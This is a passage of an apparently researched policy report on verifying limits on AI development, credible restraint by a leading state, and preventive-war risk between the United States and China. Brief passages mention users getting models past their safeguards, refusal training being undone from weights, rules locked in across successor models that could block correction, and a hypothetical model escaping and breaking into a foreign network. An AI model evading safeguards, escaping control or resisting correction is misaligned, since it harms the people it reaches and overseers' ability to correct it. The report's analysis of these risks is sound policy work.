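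Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to run models for users. Such uneven results limit the overall speed-up because people still have to do whatever the agents can't. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI says that humans remain central to AI development.

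Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. In October it reported no significant acceleration, although AI was writing most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and fast release of its Gemini 4 models, four of which had appeared in five weeks. He seems to have meant AI that helps human researchers, not AI that improves itself without them. The October figures are better evidence because they rest on measurements, but they may not cover the later models.

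Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, look more closely over eleven weeks, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

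That range would be a serious problem for anyone negotiating a breakout time. Work that would take three years at the old pace would take 2.7 years at the low end and barely one year at the high end, even if the pace then stopped rising. METR saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, but a foreign intelligence service would normally have much less evidence.

Experts also disagree about where the trend leads. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. In that case, every state with a frontier model would be less than two to three years from danger, and the September proposal's target would be out of reach without drastic cuts in chips. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that forecasters greatly overstate what AI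 can do in real research. The tasks that AI completes with 80% success are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than estimates based on benchmarks suggest.

Naam's evidence applies to METR's result because METR also relied largely on tasks with clear answers. METR's figures may therefore overstate how much research is speeding up. But OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so a breakout estimate that was right in March could have been badly out of date by October.

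### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose doubts about separating civilian from military AI came up earlier, have a general theory of why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. It is based on distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

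Inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is widespread, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, an inspector checking that a factory isn't making armed drones might learn how the country would produce all its other drones in wartime. When a technology has both problems, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, a state will demand inspections of its rival that it would never accept at home.

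They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, checking which ones arms control agreements had covered and why other negotiations failed. These cases illustrate the four combinations:

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits without on-site inspections at first | Warships in the 1920s: limits that intelligence services could check |
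| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear plants: limits with intrusive inspections | Space weapons from the 1970s: no new limits |

The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviets refused American demands for inspections. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

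The military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to distinguish. Early satellites had narrow purposes that rivals could usually identify, but by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Armies and companies had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes, so inspections would have exposed a great deal. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

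These histories fit the theory well, but politics and surveillance were changing at the same time, and only two of the technologies ever had the most favourable combination. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence because they left out technologies that only support or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors.

What inspectors must distinguish also depends on what a treaty bans. A limit on all large training runs would apply to a bank and an army alike, so inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from other computing. AI's main components differ in how easily inspectors could make that distinction.

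Data centres are most like warships because rivals can find a big one and estimate its size from outside, by its large building, heavy cooling and great demand for power. Its owner will be reluctant to let inspectors in, since the same site may serve companies, spies and soldiers, but a limit on the number and size of sites wouldn't always require inspections inside them.

**Training runs** are in the dead zone for now. To check one, inspectors would need to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing, and this information is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Better chips could produce a cryptographic record proving that they had stayed within the limit, without revealing those secrets. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop.

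Model weights are the worst case. A file of weights has no outward sign of its purpose, and its owner can copy it to any number of places, so no inspector could prove that a state had kept no copy. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." To be useful, monitoring has to catch the run before it ends.

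### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and monitor them, without capping what either could build. Each would lose some secrecy but be less likely to be surprised. He thinks even this could fail, because solving one verification problem can worsen another.

As AI gets better at spotting violations, it also gets better at extracting secrets from evidence of compliance. Suppose American data centres regularly report that they have stayed within the rules. Chinese analysts could combine those reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip purchases. They might work out how often an American company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and how fast the United States could mobilise its chips in a crisis. They could also store the data and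 analyse it again with a better model in five years.

The United States would respond by reporting less. China would then be less certain that the Americans were complying, and the deal's opponents in Beijing could insist on more intrusive checks, which would revive the original fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring tool could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

METR's visit to Anthropic is a mild example. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was an invited American nonprofit and saw the material before the company removed it. A Chinese inspector would meet far more resistance.

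Better instruments also can't determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

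Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system would reveal whether a state had complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. He also wants experts from the two countries to test such systems together before negotiations start. He admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state, and that some leakage is unavoidable.

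The nuclear record gives some reason for hope. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian reactors, yet they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. But inspectors at a large AI data centre could learn much more about the rest of a country's armed forces than the little they can learn at a reactor. Daley's bargain also appeals only to states that don't expect to win outright. A leader who believes that a short head start will bring a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to warn a rival.

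### Recognising a breakout after the fact

If monitoring failed to detect a breakout, rivals would have to recognise its result. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949, American and British weather planes fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further intelligence.

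Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, doubts that superintelligence will have any equivalent of those filters. An AI system leaves no fallout when it passes a threshold. Governments may not be able to tell when a rival's models have begun to improve themselves, and he expects them to accept that this has happened only gradually, perhaps after a long argument about what counts as superintelligence. American surprise at the efficiency of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how poorly one country can judge another's progress, even when companies publish much of their work.

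A state that used a much stronger model would probably reveal it eventually, through unusual cyberattacks or a run of scientific discoveries, so Rehman may be too pessimistic in expecting no signs. But these signs would come after the breakout, and a careful government could delay them by keeping its discoveries secret.

With the paper filters, too, the United States learned of a bomb only after it existed. That delay was tolerable because the Soviet Union still needed years to build a large arsenal. A state with a new AI model could start searching its rivals' software for flaws the same day, while their intelligence agencies were still debating whether the model existed.

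## Could a state with frontier AI reassure its rivals?

If rivals can't count on seeing an AI breakout in time, they have to judge what the leading state would do with its power. That state could try to convince them that it would leave them alone even if it became strong enough to dominate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this.

They focus on the hardest case, in which everyone expects the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. "Trampling" is their word for using that advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" means deciding not to trample anyone even when it would be easy. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, not that it is the best one.

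Some Americans would object to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint benefits America itself, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting powerful AI. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union.

### Why a promise made today may not last

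A US promise of restraint has to hold even if the United States becomes much stronger. China can punish a broken promise today, for example by restricting trade, but a dominant United States might not care. Money might also stop being an effective incentive, since a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Volpe found that in nuclear bargaining, a state's promise not to build a bomb similarly became harder to believe as the state got closer to one.

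Intentions can also change, which has been called the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is a characteristic that others can't observe, in this case how much it would want to dominate its rivals. Standard models keep the type fixed, but governments lose elections, and a leader who had no wish to dominate other countries may develop one when it becomes possible. No official has ever held this much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one would use it.

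Iran has seen an American commitment fail in roughly this way. The United States agreed to the nuclear deal under one president and left it under the next. A Chinese official weighing an American promise about AI would probably remember that.

### Which signals can an aggressive state copy?

Private assurances between diplomats are the standard example of cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and so prove little. A costly signal should be more convincing. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek:

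- **Tying hands.** The state pays only if it breaks its promise. A president might make a public pledge, for instance, and lose face by going back on it.
- **Sunk costs.** The state pays immediately, whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops.
- **Installment costs.** The state pays later, again whatever it does. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example.
- **Reducible costs.** The state pays at the start but can recover the money through its later behaviour, like a tenant who gets a deposit back.

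Their appendices compare these signals in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side loses 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive leader gains 50 by trampling its rival, which loses 100. A restrained leader gains nothing by trampling its rival. If nobody attacks or tramples, both sides get 0 before accounting for signals. Each signal subtracts 60 from the sender's payoff.

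| Signal | Aggressive state's result if it tramples | Its result if it holds back | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Hold back |
| Sunk cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 | Trample |
| Installment cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 | Trample |
| Reducible cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Hold back |

Tying hands and reducible costs work if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling, which is 50 here. If the penalty were only 40, an aggressive state would make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and gain a net 10 by breaking it.

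Even with a penalty of 60, the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces, because both kinds would rather make the pledge than be attacked. The rival is safe only because an aggressive state would now lose by breaking its word.

Sunk costs don't change what an aggressive state wants once it is dominant, because the money is gone whatever it does next. They can even deter a restrained state while an aggressive one pays. If the sunk cost is 60 and a war would cost either state 20, a restrained state would rather accept the war. An aggressive state would pay the 60, because it expects to gain 50 from using its power afterwards and so finish at −10. With these numbers, both kinds of state would pay up to 20, but only an aggressive state would pay between 20 and 70. Installment costs have the same flaw.

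Patell and Guest find one situation in which a signal would distinguish an aggressive state from a restrained one. An aggressive state may fear that if it doesn't use its lead, its rival will catch up. Suppose it counts that danger as a loss of 25, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 80. If it made the pledge, it would lose 30 by trampling and 25 by holding back, so it would rather refuse and lose 20 in a war. Only a restrained state would make the pledge. But this works only if the aggressive state would rather be attacked now than hold back later, which is a strange preference for a state that is ahead.

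A real government would also struggle to create a large enough penalty for breaking its word, which political scientists call an audience cost. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since a country may prefer being admired and rich to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own.

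### Models that lack the ability or refuse to use it

The United States could try to make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers could build models without the threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they could build models that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks. If rivals were sure of such a guarantee, they would not need to trust anyone's intentions.

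Four obstacles stand in the way.

Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and users have repeatedly got models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Removing dangerous skills is also hard, because they tend to come with general ones.

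Rivals would have to believe that the models they know about are harmless to them and that the United States has no others. Ruling out hidden models might require them to track most of the large computers in the country. A model that was harmless when tested could also become harmful later, because anyone with its weights can easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would have to show that nobody had altered the model since they tested it.

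**General research ability.** A model that refuses to design weapons can still advance the science behind them. It might invent a better sensor for studying the ocean, which engineers could then use to find submarines. To prevent this, developers would have to stop their models from helping with much useful research.

**Successor models.** A model that refuses to help violate other states' sovereignty might still help build one that doesn't refuse. Each model would have to decline to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make a rule survive many generations of models. Doing so could also be dangerous, since developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

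Progress in AI safety would help with steering, and perhaps with successors, but much less with general research. Verification would still require the United States to reveal things it wants to hide.

### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, in the hope that together they would be convincing.

One way to reassure rivals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United States has already made this promise in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A clause in a model specification would repeat it in a form that affects what the model does. The government could make the clause harder to remove by requiring a public process for changing it, auditing any removal, and letting few people use models without it.

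The clause would be a modest signal even if the government could easily get around it. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic over much narrower restrictions, so it seems unlikely to accept a model that could refuse to help in a war because the war violated another country's sovereignty.

Hardware might be a stronger constraint, because chips could contain mechanisms that limit the kinds of model they can train or run, whatever their owner wants. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. The problem of general research ability would also remain, since a chip that blocked dangerous models would still have to allow models that do ordinary science.

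They also propose changes to American institutions. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caring about sovereignty. The Pentagon could promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. It could also stop hiding such weapons in "waived" programmes, whose details go to only a handful of people in Congress.

Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, but the law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems could be over in a day and involve no troops. The law on covert action has gaps too, since a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The Trump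 administration held that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so a foreign government would have reason to doubt that Congress could stop a president who wanted to act quickly.

All of these reforms could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules for AI-derived weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

### Deposits and locks

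The more ambitious measures would give the United States something concrete to lose. In an escrow arrangement, it would deposit valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it trampled a rival. That loss is the reducible cost from the game, and in principle a large enough deposit could restrain even an aggressive government.

The arrangement has to specify when the United States gets its assets back, because an aggressive government could wait until they were returned and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the United States can keep using, such as AI chips housed in a country over which it has little control. American companies could run models on the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

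The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because a deposit that Congress would accept may be too small to restrain a country that expects AI to make it vastly richer. One speculative answer is to deposit things that AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also take its property back by force, though it would then have to overcome both the host and the main victim of its aggression at once.

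Chips are the most practical of these deposits, but losing them would hurt the United States only if it couldn't manage with the chips it had at home. It could also copy its models out of the host country before attacking anyone. To make the threat of losing the chips serious, it would have to keep a large share of its computing power abroad, where the host might seize it for reasons unrelated to an attack.

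A government could instead put locks on its weapons. "Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that fire only in response to an attack. They would need to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive them. A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace, since it would need only the missile's location. Rivals would also want proof that most of the arsenal had such locks and that nobody was building replacements without locks.

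Under automatic degradation, a mechanism would shut down something valuable, such as the power supply of military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. A rough precedent is the Iran deal's "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be much more serious with automatic degradation than with snapback, and a rival could try to cause one.

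Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of this today, and that accepting it may be unwise. Escrow and automatic degradation would penalize a state only if it broke its promise, which is the main requirement of the game. But a large enough penalty would also make American security depend on foreigners, or on sensors that could fail.

### How certain a rival needs to be

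Patell and Guest's best answer to these difficulties is that American restraint only has to seem likely enough that a rival would rather risk being trampled than start a war.

Their appendix on type shifts gives a condition for this. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, *c* the cost of war to the rival and *H* the harm it would suffer from being trampled. The rival waits only if

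*p* ≤ *c* / *H*

With the earlier numbers, this is 20/100, or 20%. The condition matters only if the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to stop the new leaders. A penalty of 60 would restrain them too, unless they valued domination at more than 60.

The same threshold applies when a rival has other doubts. It may not be sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. Suppose a rival is sure of the first two and gives the third a 40% chance. That is above the 20% threshold, so it attacks. If it instead gives each of the first two a 50% chance, its estimate of the overall risk falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, and it waits. To prevent a war, the United States would have to halve the rival's suspicion of its intentions in the first case, but would not have to reduce it at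 all in the second.

A rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. The United States would then have to keep its promise credible only until others caught up, which makes a deposit held for a limited time more useful.

This is a strong reply for now, since rivals have good reasons to doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear power. But it depends heavily on how much a rival would lose by attacking. If a rival thought it could disable American AI projects by sabotage and lose only 2 by doing so, the threshold would fall to 2%, and a 10% risk would be too high. Attacks also always succeed in the game. If they succeeded only half the time, the original threshold would double to 40%.

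Rivals' doubts about what AI can do may also disappear just when they are most needed. Each impressive new model gives rivals a reason to raise their estimate of what the next one could do. Reassurance would then depend more on American promises, which the power shift problem would make harder to believe.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, the RAND researcher who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, offers a different kind of reassurance, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make this part of its official doctrine. The two countries could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid appearing to want to subjugate anyone.

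Patell and Guest want the stronger state to promise not to abuse its power, while Mazarr wants each side to promise not to stop the other from becoming powerful. A state that expects to lead gives up little by agreeing to Mazarr's promise, but one that expects to fall behind gives up stopping its rival as a possible last resort. If China thought it was losing, an American pledge not to bomb Chinese data centres would do little to reassure it.

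Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so he adds three measures. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about Chinese and other AI programmes. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and society hard to cripple by dispersing and defending data centres, strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate after an attack.

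Resilience is the most convincing part because it doesn't depend on anyone's promises. In the game, it lowers the harm a country expects from a stronger rival. If China could reduce its loss from 100 to 40, the threshold for attacking would rise from 20% to 50%, so it could tolerate much more doubt about American intentions. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower could hope to escape retaliation. On this view, the United States could reassure China by not trying to undermine its ability to retaliate.

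But some of these elements work against each other. Each country would try to learn everything about the other's laboratories while hiding its own. An analyst who sees a data centre move underground can't easily tell whether its owner fears an attack or is preparing for a breakout. Staying even is also hard to do calmly when neither side knows exactly where the other stands, and each may invest more than the other thinks safety requires.

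The proposal depends most on countries having enough time. Mazarr assumes that AI progress will be as gradual and uneven as he predicts, and that leaders on both sides will see this and stay calm. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change everything. He published the essay in February 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. Even without a sudden leap, faster progress leaves countries less time to secure their power grids and government networks, which takes years.

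### What governments have promised

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit without major breakthroughs but with an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

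According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's state news agency continued to call it AI in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). More importantly, Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents are serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

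Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump nevertheless said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

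Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

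A state could make any of these statements without intending to show restraint. The "joint guardrails" have no content, so neither side can break them and face consequences. The language on human control has more content, but it addresses a different fear. A president could personally order a disarming attack planned by AI and still keep the promise that humans would be involved. Patell and Guest think a frightened rival needs a promise that AI won't be used against its survival, and neither leader made that promise.

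The incident channel is more useful. If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. But agreeing to the channel reveals little about a state's intentions, because an aggressive state would want one as much as a restrained state would. Patell and Guest do see value in regular talks, which can show whether intentions are changing and give governments somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments.

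Britain has proposed an agreement among more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
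- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until governments adopt standards, the compact commits nobody to anything. Britain hasn't bound itself first either, because it wants an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

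If the United States and China let foreign experts carry out independent checks, each could have evidence that didn't depend on the other's word. But Burnham wants the experts to check whether developers are managing the risks of their models. A laboratory could pass that check and still supply a government that planned to use its models against a rival.

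## Does having nowhere to stop make preventive attack more likely?

A state that can't tell where its rival's AI programme will stop, and doesn't trust its rival's promises, may consider attacking before it falls too far behind. Some American analysts now discuss this openly. Jacob Stokes is a former Obama administration official at CNAS, a Washington think tank. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he urges American officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. He discusses strikes on Chinese data centres but calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

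### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two states that agreed on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to find such a settlement.

One of his answers is the commitment problem. The power shift problem with American promises about AI is an example. A rising state may sincerely promise to respect today's terms, but nobody can hold it to them once it is stronger. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other.

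Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can offer now makes up for what its rival will lose later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Against racing to AGI*. They think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state's adversaries won't or can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate it.

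### When an attack pays

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and a war would give the winner the whole prize for good. The rising state would win with probability *p* if they fought now and *p*′ if they fought later. Each state values next period's prize at δ times this period's, so owning the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). War causes the declining state a one-off loss of *c*, measured in units of one period's prize.

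If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ) − *c*

If it waits, the most it can get this period is the entire prize. From the next period on, the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war, which is whatever it could expect from fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × [(1 − *p*′)/(1 − δ) − *c*]

Attacking is better than waiting if

δ*p*′ − *p* > *c*(1 − δ)²

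Suppose δ is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 in all, and the two sides are evenly matched today (*p* = 0.5). If *p*′ is 0.55, the left side is −0.005, and the declining state won't attack even if war costs it nothing. If *p*′ is 0.7, the left side is 0.13, and by this formula the state attacks unless *c* exceeds 13.

But 13 is more than the whole prize is worth. The formula gives that figure because it assumes the rising state can push its rival's share below zero. If the worst a rival can suffer is to lose the prize entirely, waiting is worth at least 1, the prize for this period. Attacking is worth 5 − *c*, so it is better than waiting only if *c* is below 4. The higher figure would apply only if the rising state could also take things outside the prize, as it might if it threatened its rival's survival.

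| Cost of war (*c*) | Attack pays if *p*′ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 4 or more | never |

The prospect of moderate losses in a war does surprisingly little to keep a declining state from attacking, because it also weakens that state's bargaining position later. The rising state will know that its rival wants to avoid war and will offer it less.

A credible stopping point caps *p*′. If the rising state could stop at 0.55 and its rival could see that it had stopped, the rival would have no reason to attack. Nuclear retaliation raises *c* instead. Once *c* reaches 4, the rival does better by not attacking, however strong the rising state becomes, so a country with secure nuclear weapons might not need a stopping point to be safe from preventive war. Iran had no such weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it.

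However, retaliation is never certain. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the prize. Even if a strike on data centres had no other downside, it would not be worthwhile if it had more than a 4% chance of starting that war. But a leader confident of keeping the risk at 1% might order the strike.

The speed of the shift also matters. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in four equal steps, one per period, attacking is never worthwhile, even if war does no damage, because the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss of power. A slow rise can therefore prevent war without any stopping point. Recursive self-improvement is dangerous partly because it could compress the four steps into one.

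### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a programme would defeat itself. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what China and Russia would do if they shared that belief.

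In the model's terms, both would expect *p*′ to be close to 1. They would see a project that might cancel their nuclear deterrents as a threat to their survival, and might judge that bombing American data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than waiting.

The United States could still retaliate, because the attack would have to come before superintelligence existed. Katzke and Futerman grant that a full nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They cite a war game in which states that were behind in an AI race regularly turned to direct military conflict, but this is weak evidence because the players faced no real risk of retaliation.

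They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find none of them attractive:

- **Rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would mean.** Then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The United States hides how close it is.** This would mean hiding the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers from Chinese intelligence.
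- **Rivals think they might win.** They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

Tighter security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the model weights, China keeps up and the American lead is worth little. Stopping the theft would give China more reason to use force. If the work were moved to a few heavily guarded sites, an attacker would also need to hit fewer targets.

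The argument is effective against people who believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that racing to it is safe. It is less useful for judging how likely an attack is, because Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it. Their third way also looks much like the present. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and a government that expects to keep up has little reason to start a war.

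They then argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to race.

Supporters of racing see different payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, set out as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

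The two sides disagree about whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is far worse, because the winner might lose control of its own AI or see a small group use it to seize power at home. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding such shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. This won't persuade a president who trusts American engineers to control superintelligence. Even in a trust dilemma, the amount of trust required depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10 in Katzke and Futerman's version, a state would race once it thought its rival more likely than not to race.

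### Why leaders might hold back

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They kept both findings in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

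Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes four variables for assessing the risk of a preventive attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

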